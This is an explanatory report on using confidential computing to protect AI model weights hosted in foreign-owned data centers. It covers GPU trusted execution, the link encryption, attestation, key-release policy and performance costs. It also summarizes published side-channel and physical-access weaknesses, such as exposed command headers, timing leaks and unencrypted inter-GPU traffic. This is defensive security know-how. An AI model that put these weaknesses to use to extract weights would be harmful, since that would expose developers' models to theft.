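# Confidential computing for AI model weights hosted by foreign operators

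## What is confidential computing, and why would a developer want it abroad?

Confidential computing lets software run on a computer without the computer's operators seeing what the software is working on. The usual definition comes from *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group of hardware vendors, cloud providers and software developers. It describes protecting data while a processor works on them, by doing the work inside special hardware that can give outsiders evidence of its own state. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by elsiejang1, describes how banks can use it to look for fraud across customer records that they may not show one another, and how hospitals can use it to pool patient data. AI developers want it to protect the weights of their models, and they need it most when a model runs in a data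 center that somebody else owns. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the whole field, ranks confidential computing fourth in importance.

### What a thief of weights gets

A trained language model consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts its training text well, and the model then computes every answer through a long series of multiplications between the weights and the user's input. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. At one byte each, one trillion weights take up 10¹² bytes, or 1 terabyte (TB), which fits on a single solid-state drive. Copying them over a link of 10 gigabits per second takes 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds, a little over thirteen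 minutes.

RAND (2024), a policy research organization, singled out weights for protection because they are the product of all the data, algorithmic work, and computing that go into training. The computing alone reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a thief avoids all of these costs. To use stolen weights, according to RAND, a thief needs the model's architecture, which specifies which multiplications to do in which order, and computing power for inference (running a finished model to get answers). The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the weights. RAND put the cost of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and a data center serving the model already has the computing power.

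A developer cannot cancel a stolen copy of its weights as it would a stolen password, because the file works on any suitable machine, with no account to suspend or connection to cut. The developer also can't see how people use the copy, and a little further training can remove the model's refusals. By 2024 RAND had described one leading model, and perhaps a second, as "irreversibly leaked"; its notes point to Meta's language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. The damage is limited over time as newer models overtake the stolen one, but this matters much less to a thief who wants a single dangerous capability now than to one who hopes to keep up with the developer. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, add that weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, which a rival could use in its own next model.

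Confidential computing does not stop anyone from imitating a model by training on its answers. Townsend (2026) reported in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that leaked reasoning traces could make this cheaper.

### The gap that ordinary encryption leaves

Data can sit on a disk ("at rest"), move across a network ("in transit") or pass through a processor ("in use"). Ordinary encryption protects data well in the first two states. The developer can send the 1 TB file abroad and store it on the host's disks, and the host can't read it without the key.

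The machine must decrypt the weights file before the model can answer a question, because multiplying by a weight requires its actual value. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stay encrypted throughout, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference. A readable copy of the weights therefore has to exist in the machine for as long as the service runs, which for a commercial model means day and night.

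On an ordinary server, anyone who controls the operating system can read the memory of the programs it manages, including that copy. So can anyone who controls the hypervisor, the software that lets several virtual machines share one physical server. Cohere's *Security Model*, which the AI developer wrote for its customers, states that the infrastructure supplier can "read anything in host memory" unless confidential computing is in place.

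### How the hardware keeps the operator out

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor whose contents the operating system, the hypervisor and the administrator are not meant to read or alter. The Confidential Computing Consortium asks that outsiders be unable to view or change the data inside, or to change the code. The processor does this mainly by encrypting the environment's memory with keys that the host's software never holds. It also detects attempts to corrupt that memory or replay old contents into it, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains for one current combination of Intel processors and NVIDIA chips. Debugging tools stay off because they would let an operator pause the program and inspect it. The protection has to be in hardware because the operator controls all the software, and whoever controls a lower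 layer of a computer can usually undo a safeguard in the layer above.

A confidential virtual machine (CVM) is a TEE that contains a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. Earlier designs such as Intel's SGX protected only part of a program, which programmers had to write for the purpose, whereas a CVM runs existing software with little or no change. However, the extra operating system and its services give an attacker more code to attack. Software on the host's side still creates and destroys the CVM, according to the Linux kernel documentation, so the host can switch the model off at any time. Because a model does its arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs), the protection has to cover those as well. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, credits GPU support with making TEEs practical for AI.

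The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy, according to the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency. A component is "trusted" in this sense if its failure would break the protection, whether or not anyone has good reason to rely on it. Confidential computing makes the base smaller. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) notes that Intel TDX removes the hypervisor from it. TDX also removes the host's operating system and administrators. The processor, the GPU, their firmware, the companies that make them and the software inside the CVM must still be trusted. A bug in the program that loads and runs the model can leak the weights, and NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists vulnerable inference code as something confidential computing does not protect against.

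Remote attestation is the procedure by which a machine proves to a distant party what hardware it is and what software it has loaded. In *RFC 9334*, a reference text for internet engineers, an attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises the evidence, and a relying party decides what to do with the result. In the Consortium's worked example, the verifier opens a secure channel and sends a fresh challenge. Hardware on the attester's side gathers measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of the firmware and software it has loaded, and signs them together with the challenge, using an attestation key inside the chip. The verifier then checks the signature, compares the measurements with values it already accepts, and confirms that the report contains its challenge, which prevents reuse of an old report. When a developer serves a model this way, the key that decrypts the stored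 weights inside the protected memory is released only if the report passes these checks. The report describes the machine only at the moment the hardware signed it, and the evidence in the Consortium's example does not show who is physically near the server.

### A campus that someone else owns

A developer could keep the 1 TB model at home and serve foreign customers over the internet instead of placing it in racks on a foreign host's campus. But in a reference design for placing closed models on customers' premises, NVIDIA says that customers want to process sensitive data in environments they control and that heavy users want to escape metered prices. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* adds regulation, response times and rules about where data may reside. Governments also have reasons to favor hosting abroad, since a state that pays for data centers usually wants them on its soil,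 and American policy since July 2025 has favored exporting chips, models and software together.

The nearest real counterpart is the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, the company leading it, answers to Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, described a planned 5-gigawatt campus, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. According to its sources, officials were quietly redrawing the plan after Iranian strikes, and the single campus would probably become a network of sites across the country. That would mean more buildings to guard against physical access. OpenAI has nonetheless signed a series of agreements in Abu Dhabi, some of them for public-sector uses, as Lee (2026) reported in November in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi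 partnerships across energy, government, investment*.

RAND argued that the size of frontier weights helps the developer, because it makes copying easier to notice and block. That is true where the developer monitors the network, but on the foreign campus the host owns the network, and the thirteen-minute copy would cross cables that only the host monitors. The developer therefore has to rely on encrypting the weights in use for protection that a guarded perimeter provides at home.

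Each of these servers involves three parties, none of which has reason to trust the other two completely. The developer wants to hide the model's weights and architecture from the host and the customer. The customer wants to hide its prompts and the model's answers from the host and, often, from the developer. The host has less to hide, but it needs to protect its cluster from malicious code that a tenant might bring in, and it benefits commercially from being able to show the others that it cannot see their secrets. A system can hide the customer's data without hiding the model, or hide the model without hiding the customer's data.

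On a foreign campus, the host and the customer may also be closely linked. Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, a partner in the Abu Dhabi project, has said that the project's first phase will have enough capacity to connect every government agency in the country to the most advanced models. The state would then be a customer of a data center that its own security adviser controls, and a developer couldn't count on it to object if the host tampered with the machines.

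### Three grades of host

How well the hardware resists attack depends on what the host can access and for how long, so it helps to distinguish three kinds of host.

Confidential computing exists mainly to keep out an attacker who fully controls a machine's software without touching the machine. This could be an administrator or an outside hacker with the administrator's credentials. Either can replace the operating system, run a modified hypervisor, copy the disks and record all network traffic, perhaps from another city. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker controls everything outside the TEE, and NVIDIA names a host administrator reading the virtual machine's memory as the first thing its design protects against.

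Data center technicians replace failed parts, which gives them minutes at an open server. In that time, a technician can plug a device into a spare port, pull out a memory module while it still holds data, or fit an interposer, a small circuit that sits between a chip and its socket or slot and records the signals passing through. The Confidential Computing Consortium counts several attacks of this kind as basic ones that confidential computing should address, including reading chilled memory chips and monitoring the lines between components. Technicians are limited mostly by time and the risk of being noticed, since the server drops offline, a camera may cover the aisle, and colleagues may ask questions.

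The owner of the servers, or the state behind the owner, has permanent possession of them and a laboratory. Nobody can catch the owner opening its own servers. It can also buy more machines of the same model, practice on them, ruin a few and wait for a better technique. The Consortium says confidential computing generally doesn't cover attacks that need long-term or invasive access, such as scraping a chip down or probing it with an electron microscope. Its stated aim is to make an attack not "economically or logically viable", but it concedes that nation-states may weigh the costs differently from other attackers. In the running example, the weights cost a great deal to produce, and the owner needs to extract them from only one server, once. The owner can also keep the encrypted weights from the disks for years, in case the weight key leaks or the cipher is broken.

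The threat a host poses can change even if the servers stay where they are. Under a contract with a commercial operator, the developer may in practice have to defend only against administrators and a few supervised technicians. If the operator's government orders it to cooperate, the developer faces an adversary that controls the same servers and has a laboratory in which to examine them.

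## How does a GPU hide model weights from the machine's operator?

The 1 TB of weights arrive at the foreign campus encrypted, but the GPUs that serve the model need them in plaintext. On the way from disk to GPU, the weights pass through the server's main memory and over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its add-in cards. The host can access both. NVIDIA's confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted wherever they are outside the processor and GPU packages. Inside the packages, it relies on circuits that block the host's access.

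NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, and it was the first commercial version for any GPU. Much of the firmware and software is closed, so outsiders depend on NVIDIA's papers and on reverse engineering. Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University reverse-engineered the system on an H100 server for *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). They added logging to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepted calls from the closed parts, and checked what they saw against NVIDIA's patents.

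### From the disk to the chip

Once the machine has passed attestation, the key broker sends the weight key to a CVM on the server's processor, where software decrypts the weights. A circuit in the processor's memory controller encrypts the CVM's memory with a temporary key, so the weights are plaintext in the processor's caches and registers but ciphertext in the memory modules. Researchers with physical access have still found ways around this encryption.

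An administrator who can log in to the CVM can read its data without breaking any encryption. Many data centers use Kubernetes, a program that starts and manages software across many servers. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnclaveX* that a Kubernetes administrator can run a command inside a CVM that Kubernetes manages and read the data there. Their system gives keys only to an application whose measurement it has checked, and it disables memory dumps in the CVM's operating system. A developer needs protection of this kind unless it manages the cluster itself.

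The GPU cannot read the CVM's private memory, because the processor bars outside devices from it. NVIDIA's software therefore passes the weights through a bounce buffer, a stretch of ordinary memory that the CVM, the GPU and the host can all read. Software in the CVM encrypts each piece of the weights before putting it in the buffer, using a key that only the CVM and the GPU hold. A copy engine, the part of the GPU that moves data, fetches the piece across PCIe, checks that nobody has altered it, decrypts it and writes it into the GPU's memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* traced traffic in the other direction, from GPU to processor, and found pieces of about 517 kilobytes. At that size, loading the 1 TB model would take almost two million pieces.

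For a single H100, the states of the weights along the way are these:

| Where the weights are | State | What keeps the host from reading them |
|---|---|---|
| Host's disks and network | Ciphertext | The host lacks the weight key |
| Processor's caches and registers | Plaintext | The processor isolates the CVM |
| CVM's private memory | Ciphertext | The memory key never leaves the processor |
| Bounce buffer and PCIe link | Ciphertext | Only the CVM and the GPU hold the session keys |
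| GPU's memory | Plaintext | A firewall, and the sealed chip package |
| GPU's compute units | Plaintext | The same |

### The cipher on the link

When the CVM starts, its GPU driver and a control processor inside the GPU use Diffie-Hellman key exchange to agree on a secret over a channel that others can read. They derive all their working keys from this secret. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys for the H100. Of these, 32 belong to the eight copy engines, which use different keys for each direction of transfer and for ordinary programs and the operating system's kernel.

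Data cross the link under AES-GCM, a widely used cipher, with 256-bit keys. The cipher turns the key and a number called the initialization vector (IV) into a stream of random-looking bits, S, and combines S with the plaintext P by exclusive-or (⊕), which gives the ciphertext C. If the same key and IV served for two messages, the streams would be identical and would cancel out:

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = (P₁ ⊕ S) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ S) = P₁ ⊕ P₂

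If two messages were encrypted with the same key and IV, anyone who knew one could work out the other. A host with close ties to a customer might well know some messages, because the customer's prompts cross the same link. The H100 therefore changes the IV with every message (Nertney 2023, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*). AES-GCM also attaches a tag, computed from the key and the ciphertext, so decryption fails if anyone has altered the message. The sender and receiver each keep their own count of the IV, so decryption also fails if the host records a valid message and sends it again later.

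Because an IV must never repeat under one key, each key can encrypt only a limited number of messages, which Nertney gives as 2⁹⁶ − 1. At 10 gigabytes (GB) per second and 517 kilobytes per message, a link carries about 20,000 messages a second and would take far longer than the age of the universe to reach that limit. Yet NVIDIA (2025), in release notes from August, lists IV exhaustion as a known problem that crashes applications in its mode for eight Hopper GPUs. The part of the IV that counts upward is therefore presumably much shorter than 96 bits.

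That mode also had no way to change keys while a CVM was running, and neither did the first release for the B200, the main data-center GPU of Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. NVIDIA warns users of the eight-GPU mode that an attacker with physical or administrator access could record the ciphertext and try to break it, and that users must restart the CVM to get fresh keys. The risk to the weights looks small, since they cross the link once per load and nobody knows of a practical attack on AES-256. A host willing to wait might do better to record the key exchange, because a large quantum computer could break ordinary Diffie-Hellman.

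### Plaintext behind a firewall

The weights end up in the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the compute chip in the same package. On the H100 they stay there as plaintext while the service runs. Nertney writes that the compute engines work on unencrypted data and that the HBM "is not encrypted", because NVIDIA considers it safe from common physical tools such as interposers. An interposer needs a socket or slot, like the ones that hold ordinary memory modules on a motherboard, but the wires between an H100 and its HBM never leave the package.

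The GPU protects HBM from software through access control. A PCIe device normally exposes its control registers and memory to the processor, so an administrator of the machine can read and write them freely. Confidential mode switches on a firewall that hides most of the registers and blocks the processor from most of the GPU's memory. NVIDIA calls the blocked memory the compute protected region. The firewall also restricts programs on the GPU, so a faulty one can't leak weights into memory that the host can read. Once a compute engine has accessed the protected region, the GPU blocks that engine from all memory outside it, and the copy engines encrypt whatever they copy out of the region.

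Gu and colleagues tested the firewall from the host's side. Their program read the H100's whole 16-megabyte register window four bytes at a time, with confidential mode off and then on, making about 4.2 million reads in each mode. With the mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned values. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, which also prevents the host from telling a hidden register from one that doesn't exist, but 1,042 locations still returned values. Some registers have to stay open so that the host can manage the card, but NVIDIA has not documented what these contain. Gu and colleagues ask it to do so. Until it does, outsiders can't rule out that one of them leaks sensitive information.

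Confidential mode also disables JTAG, a standard port for testing and debugging chips. It turns off the performance counters too, because a record of how busy each part of the GPU is can help someone infer what it is computing. The baseboard management controller, a small separate computer through which technicians run a server remotely, can read only basic data about the card's health. NVIDIA's developer mode keeps the encryption on and leaves the counters available, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation.

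The host controls whether the GPU runs in confidential mode and can switch the mode off with a command over PCIe or through the management controller. The change takes effect only after a reset, which destroys the session keys and locks the GPU's memory until the firmware has wiped it. Switching the mode off therefore stops the model without giving the host readable weights.

The CVM is a more promising target for a host attacking through software, because it holds the weights before they move to the GPU and has full control over the GPU's configuration. Gu and colleagues conclude that breaking into the CVM also undermines the GPU's protection.

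### Whether newer GPUs encrypt their memory

The evidence suggests that the B200's HBM still holds plaintext, although NVIDIA has not stated this as plainly as it did for the H100. In *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) describe encrypted connections between GPUs as new in Blackwell, but they do not mention HBM encryption. According to the August release notes, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, a server card whose memory chips sit outside the GPU's package, encrypts the traffic to that memory. The B200 entry contains no such statement. NVIDIA seems to encrypt memory where an interposer could reach the wires, but not HBM.

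*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes the weights as encrypted in GPU memory, but it measured only speed and assumed the system was secure. It found that confidential mode did not affect the speed of computation or HBM. This would be expected if the HBM held plaintext, though very fast encryption could produce the same result.

NVIDIA describes the protections in Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, more vaguely. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says that the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, "protects GPU execution, memory, and register states", which could describe either encryption or a firewall like the H100's. VentureBeat reported that the rack "encrypts every bus", meaning every connection that carries data between components, but did not specify whether this includes the short wires between a GPU and its HBM. A developer planning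 for either generation should assume that the weights are in plaintext in HBM until NVIDIA documents otherwise.

The lack of encryption in HBM matters little against an administrator, who has to get past the firewall either way, but it matters more against an owner with a laboratory. If such an owner finds a way to read HBM inside a running package, the weights there are unencrypted.

### What the host can still see

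Encrypting messages doesn't hide that they exist. Gu and colleagues identified six routes by which data travel between a CVM and an H100, and checked each for anything the host could read or change.

The driver encrypts the content of each command it sends to the GPU's control processor but leaves the queue's headers as plaintext in shared memory. The host can find them by scanning memory for a page whose first entry is the page's own address, because the table that lists the queue's addresses begins that way. The headers show when commands pass and how many parts they have, and the host can often infer the type of a command that has several parts. The host can also change the pointers that mark the next command in the queue. Gu and colleagues think that this could let it reorder, repeat or drop commands, although it cannot alter what a command contains.

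Transfer timing also leaks a little information. Researchers logged 4,394 small memory transfers between the driver and the control processor over the life of one confidential virtual machine. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took markedly longer than transfers of 8 to 256 bytes, so a host watching the channel could tell large ones from small ones. The researchers also found a weakness in the wiping of freed GPU memory. The driver signs the wipe command so that nobody can alter it, but the security processor that carries it out can only decrypt, so it sends its completion notice unprotected and the host could tamper with it.

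None of this exposed any weights, but the host gains clues about what the GPU is doing and, in some cases, limited influence over the order of its operations. Gu and colleagues reported the findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the headers and evening out the response times. Before this kind of encryption existed, other researchers had shown that someone monitoring the memory and PCIe buses could reconstruct a model, an attack that is now much more difficult.

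The weights travel through CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on its GPUs. Gu and colleagues could see less of this route than of any other because the relevant parts of CUDA are closed-source. They saw CUDA fetch keys for the copy engines and inferred that it encrypts user data with them, but they rated the route's confidentiality and integrity as unknown.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* fills part of this gap. While 8.25 gibibytes moved from a B200 to the CVM, a probe on the decryption library counted 8.44 gibibytes, so practically all of the traffic had been encrypted. Copies in the other direction, the one used to load weights, ran at about 10 GB per second with one processor thread, no faster with four, and at only 5.4 GB per second with sixteen, which suggests that encryption on a single core was limiting their speed. Both results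 make it likely that the weights cross the link as ciphertext, but neither shows whether CUDA handles its keys and IVs correctly.

### When the model needs several GPUs

A server with eight H100s, which have 80 GB of memory each, holds 640 GB, too little for the 1 TB model. Eight H200s, a Hopper model with 141 GB each, hold 1,128 GB, which leaves little room for anything besides the weights. Eight B200s, with 183 GB of usable memory each, hold 1,464 GB. The GPUs in such a server constantly exchange results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, and through switch chips on the same board.

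These exchanges consist mostly of intermediate results, because the weights stay in the GPU that loaded them. Intermediate results can still reveal weights. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W to produce y = Wx. Someone who records as many independent inputs as x has entries, with the matching outputs, can arrange them as matrices X and Y and solve for W = YX⁻¹. Recovery would be far harder in a real model, because nonlinear steps come between the points where data cross NVLink and rounding makes the values inexact. But the server's owner can record for months and, if it is also a customer, choose the inputs. Plaintext on NVLink therefore reveals information about customers' prompts and may also reveal the weights.

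Hopper GPUs do not encrypt NVLink traffic. In a 2023 paper, Nertney described encrypted NVLink transfers for the H100 but warned that early software might not support everything in the paper. The first releases allowed only one GPU per CVM. NVIDIA then added a mode called Protected PCIe, which assigns all eight GPUs and four switches of a server to a single CVM and encrypts the PCIe traffic but not the NVLink traffic. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA left NVLink unencrypted for performance. This makes some sense against software attacks, since one CVM controls every device on the NVLink network and no other tenant has access to it, but it does not protect against someone who taps the connections on the board.

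Blackwell has encryption hardware in NVLink, but software support came later. In August 2025, NVIDIA still supported only one B200 per confidential virtual machine (CVM). In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user later confirmed a working system of eight B200s with driver version 590. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* now lists both the B200 and its successor, the B300, as supporting up to eight GPUs with encrypted NVLink.

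Blackwell can also work without the bounce buffer. Under a standard called TDISP, the CVM checks the GPU and then lets it read private memory directly, while hardware at each end encrypts the PCIe link. This would remove the slow software encryption and might hide some of the headers that Gu and colleagues found exposed. The processor, GPU and software must all support it. The Linux kernel gained its first support in February 2026, but according to the Blackwell benchmark, the remaining hardware and driver support was not yet shipping on its system in June.

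Eight GPUs are enough for the 1 TB model, but not for the largest models. A model with three trillion weights at one byte each needs at least 17 B200s, which takes three servers. In confidential mode, GPUs in different servers can't exchange data directly over the network as they usually do, so the data has to go through both servers' processors and bounce buffers. The Vera Rubin NVL72 avoids this by treating the whole rack, with its 72 GPUs and 36 processors, as one protected domain. According to an NVIDIA briefing reported in CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, the confidential computing built into the rack's Vera processors makes this possible.

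| Generation | GPUs in one protected group | Traffic between GPUs | HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | 1, or 8 with Protected PCIe | Plaintext | Plaintext on the H100 |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Up to 8 | Ciphertext | No encryption documented |
| Rubin (NVL72) | 72 | Ciphertext | "Protected", no encryption documented |

### What it costs in speed

Confidential mode barely slows the arithmetic. The slowdown occurs mainly where data or commands cross a boundary, and its size varies greatly with the software and workload. In the table below, the B200 results come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, the B300 results from NVIDIA, and the H200 results from Schambach and colleagues. All three sets of tests used Intel processors with TDX. Throughput is the number of tokens the system produces per second.

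| Hardware and model | Conditions | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights) | 32 requests at once, 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out | About 1.5% |
| 8 B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 | Same | About 3% |
| 8 B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 | Same, but 256 tokens out | 14.4% |
| 1 B200, Qwen3-8B | Unmodified serving software, 16 to 64 requests | 34% to 39% |
| 1 B200, Qwen2.5-72B | Patched serving software, 1 to 32 requests, 256 tokens out | Under 1% |
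| B300s, Qwen3.5-397B | Patched serving software, 4 to 256 requests | 1.0% to 7.5% |
| 1 H200, Llama-3.1-8B | Batches of 1 to 64 requests, 128 tokens in and out | 62.8% falling to 35.0% |

In confidential mode, much of the slowdown on a single GPU comes from launching programs, because the processor sends each launch command through the encrypted control path. On the B200, this raised the time per launch from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds, an increase of about 12 microseconds. The serving program vLLM made about 185 launches for every step in which the model adds one token to each answer, so the predicted delay is about 2.2 milliseconds per step. In a test with the model Qwen3.5-9B and eight requests at a time, confidential mode lengthened each step by 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79. Larger batches spread the same delay over more tokens. Recording the whole step as one graph, which the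 GPU replays from a single launch, removes nearly all of the delay. In a synthetic test, this cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

Unmodified software also loses time when it copies finished tokens back to the CPU. Normally the GPU starts on the next token while the copy is under way. In confidential mode it has to wait for the copy to finish, and in the Qwen3-8B test the share of time it was busy fell from 74% to 57%. A patch that moves the copying to a separate thread restores the overlap. According to the benchmark, this patch brings the loss below 1%, but that result comes from a larger model than the one that lost 34% to 39%, so comparing the two rows doesn't isolate the patch's effect.

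Encrypted NVLink adds overhead that patches cannot remove. It reduced bandwidth between B200s by 10% to 18% and raised the delay for a short message from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. The GPUs exchange the most data while the model reads the prompt, so the slowdown takes up a larger share of the total time when the answer is short. This explains the 14.4% loss with answers of 256 tokens. With prompts of 32,768 tokens and answers of 2,048, the benchmark found no measurable loss, because the GPUs spend more of their time computing. Training on eight B200s lost 10% to 13% of its performance, and 24% in a lower-precision number format, because the GPUs exchange data throughout training.

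The B200 figures come from the company Confidential.ai and the B300 figures from NVIDIA, and NVIDIA at least benefits from reporting a low loss. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal speed, but its own results show an average loss of about 5% for prompts of 1,024 tokens and 3% for prompts of 8,192. These figures are compatible with the much larger losses that Schambach and colleagues measured on the H200. Their tests used an older GPU, different serving software, and a small model with short answers and small batches, which is the worst case for fixed delays. A developer with good engineers can probably keep the loss for a large model on Blackwell below 10%, so neither the developer nor the host has much commercial reason to turn the protection off.

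Confidential mode slows the loading of weights, but the delay hardly matters. In the benchmark, data moved to one GPU at about 10 GB per second in one test and 3.5 GB per second in another, compared with 51.6 GB per second without confidential mode. At those speeds, loading the 1 TB model onto eight B200s in parallel, with 125 GB going to each, would take between 13 and 36 seconds, compared with about 2.5 seconds without encryption.

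### Which accelerators have it

Hopper is the first generation of NVIDIA data-center GPUs with this protection. According to Nertney, earlier GPUs led up to it: the V100 added authenticated firmware, the T4 added encrypted firmware, and the Ampere generation, which includes the A100, added a separate chip that checks the firmware. None of these features hides a model from the machine's operator, so a developer cannot use a foreign host's A100s to keep weights hidden. The August 2025 release notes also list minimum firmware versions for confidential mode on the H20 and H800, which NVIDIA made for the Chinese market.

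AMD makes both processors and GPUs, but its SEV-SNP protects a CVM on an AMD processor, the kind Gu and colleagues used with their H100. It does not protect weights after they move to an accelerator. To protect them there, the accelerator needs an identity key fixed in the chip at the factory, a way to attest its firmware, engines that decrypt data arriving over the link, and a firewall around its memory. AMD's SEV-TIO, which lets a CVM connect directly to a trusted device, also depends on the device having these features.

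The three sets of tests in the table above and the study by Gu and colleagues all used NVIDIA hardware, so a developer can't rely on them for AMD's Instinct GPUs, Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. For any of these, a developer should assume that the host can read the weights until the maker has documented all four parts and outsiders have tested them. Gu and colleagues cite research that developed similar protection for Graphcore's IPU and for neural processing units, where researchers could change the hardware more freely than they can with NVIDIA's GPUs.

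## How does the developer decide which machines get the weight key?

The developer keeps the weight key in a key broker, a service that releases the key only to a machine whose attestation reports meet the developer's conditions. The right chips alone don't guarantee that a server protects the weights, because the host picks the firmware, launches the CVM and can leave the GPUs' confidential mode off. The host stores the encrypted 1 TB weight file on its disks, so it could decrypt the weights if it obtained the 32-byte AES-256 key.

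### One release, step by step

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* and the 2025 design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the same main steps. The host launches the CVM from an image that the developer built. A small program inside the CVM contacts the verifier, which replies with a nonce, a random number that it accepts only once. Every attestation report must include the nonce so that the host can't reuse an old report.

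The program in the CVM also creates a pair of keys for this one exchange. The private key stays in the CVM's protected memory, and the public key, pk, may travel openly. The program hashes the nonce and the public key together,

d = H(n ‖ pk)

where H is a hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end, and asks the processor for a report that includes d. The processor adds the CVM's measurement, its own firmware versions and settings such as whether debugging is on, and signs the whole report with its attestation key. If the host replaces pk with a public key of its own, the verifier's recalculation of d gives a different result. If the host changes d to match, the signature fails.

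If the developer checked only the processor's report, the host could attach a GPU with confidential mode off and read the weights from its memory. The program therefore asks each of the server's eight B200s for a signed report on its firmware and mode, again including the nonce. The nonce shows that all nine reports are new, but not that the nine chips are in the same server. For that, the developer relies on the software in the CVM, which collects the GPU reports itself and is measured in the processor's report.

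The verifier now checks the signatures. A correct signature shows that the signer had the matching private key, but the host could generate its own key pair and sign a perfect fake report in software. The verifier therefore also checks the chip's certificate, which the manufacturer signs to confirm that a public key belongs to a genuine chip. It follows the chain of certificates up to a root certificate from AMD, Intel or NVIDIA that the developer stored in advance.

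A certificate can remain valid after someone has stolen the key it certifies. Manufacturers therefore publish lists of revoked certificates, and the verifier checks every certificate in the chain against them. This excludes keys the manufacturer knows are compromised. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* requires attestation to fail when revocation data are missing or out of date. Otherwise, a host that controls the network could block the latest list and keep using a revoked chip.

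Next come the measurements. As a machine starts, it hashes each component before running it and folds the result into a running value:

Mₙₑₓₜ = H(M ‖ H(component))

The final value depends on every component and on their order. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* explains that changing the driver, kernel or inference server changes the value. Launching the CVM with a different number of virtual processors also changes it. The verifier compares the values with reference measurements, which the developer can calculate for its own image and NVIDIA publishes for its GPU firmware and drivers. A machine running a modified serving program, such as one with an extra line that copies the weights to disk, fails the comparison.

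The broker then applies the developer's policy to the verified reports. If they pass, it encrypts the weight key K with the CVM's public key from the report and sends the result. A host could run a fake CVM, forward the broker's nonce to a genuine server elsewhere and return that server's report as its own. The report would pass every check, but the broker would encrypt K with the genuine server's public key, so the host couldn't decrypt it.

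An attestation report normally covers only what the machine loaded at launch, so it misses containers (packaged programs) that Kubernetes starts later. *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes how two different containers on one machine can have the same attestation, so that either could fetch the other's secrets. Confidential AI, the company behind the paper and the B200 benchmark, had to create a separate identity for each workload, covering both the program and its startup arguments. A developer that serves one model from one fixed image avoids most of this problem.

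### A policy for the running example

The policy below is an example for the 1 TB model on servers with eight B200s each. The processor's firmware version comes from NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, and the time limits are illustrative.

Release the weight key to a CVM only if:

1. Its reports include a nonce that the verifier issued within the last 60 seconds and has not accepted before.
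2. The processor's certificate leads to AMD's root certificate, and the processor is on the developer's list of chips delivered to this campus.
3. The processor runs SEV-SNP firmware 1.55 or later, with debugging off.
4. The CVM's measurement matches the serving image that the developer currently approves.
5. Eight different B200s from the same list have sent reports, with confidential mode on, developer mode off, and firmware that matches NVIDIA's reference values.
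6. The revocation lists are less than 24 hours old and include none of the certificates.
7. The request comes during a start or restart that the host announced and an employee of the developer approved.

Otherwise, refuse and log the condition that failed.

The list of chips in conditions 2 and 5 matters more against a state than against an administrator. Without it, any genuine server of the right type could obtain the key, including one that the host's government bought through an intermediary and set up in a laboratory. With the list, an attacker has to use one of the delivered chips. However, the reports don't include the server's location, so the host could still move a listed server to the laboratory.

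The developer can build further conditions into the image, because the host cannot change the image without changing its measurement. For example, the serving program could load the weights only if encryption between the GPUs is on.

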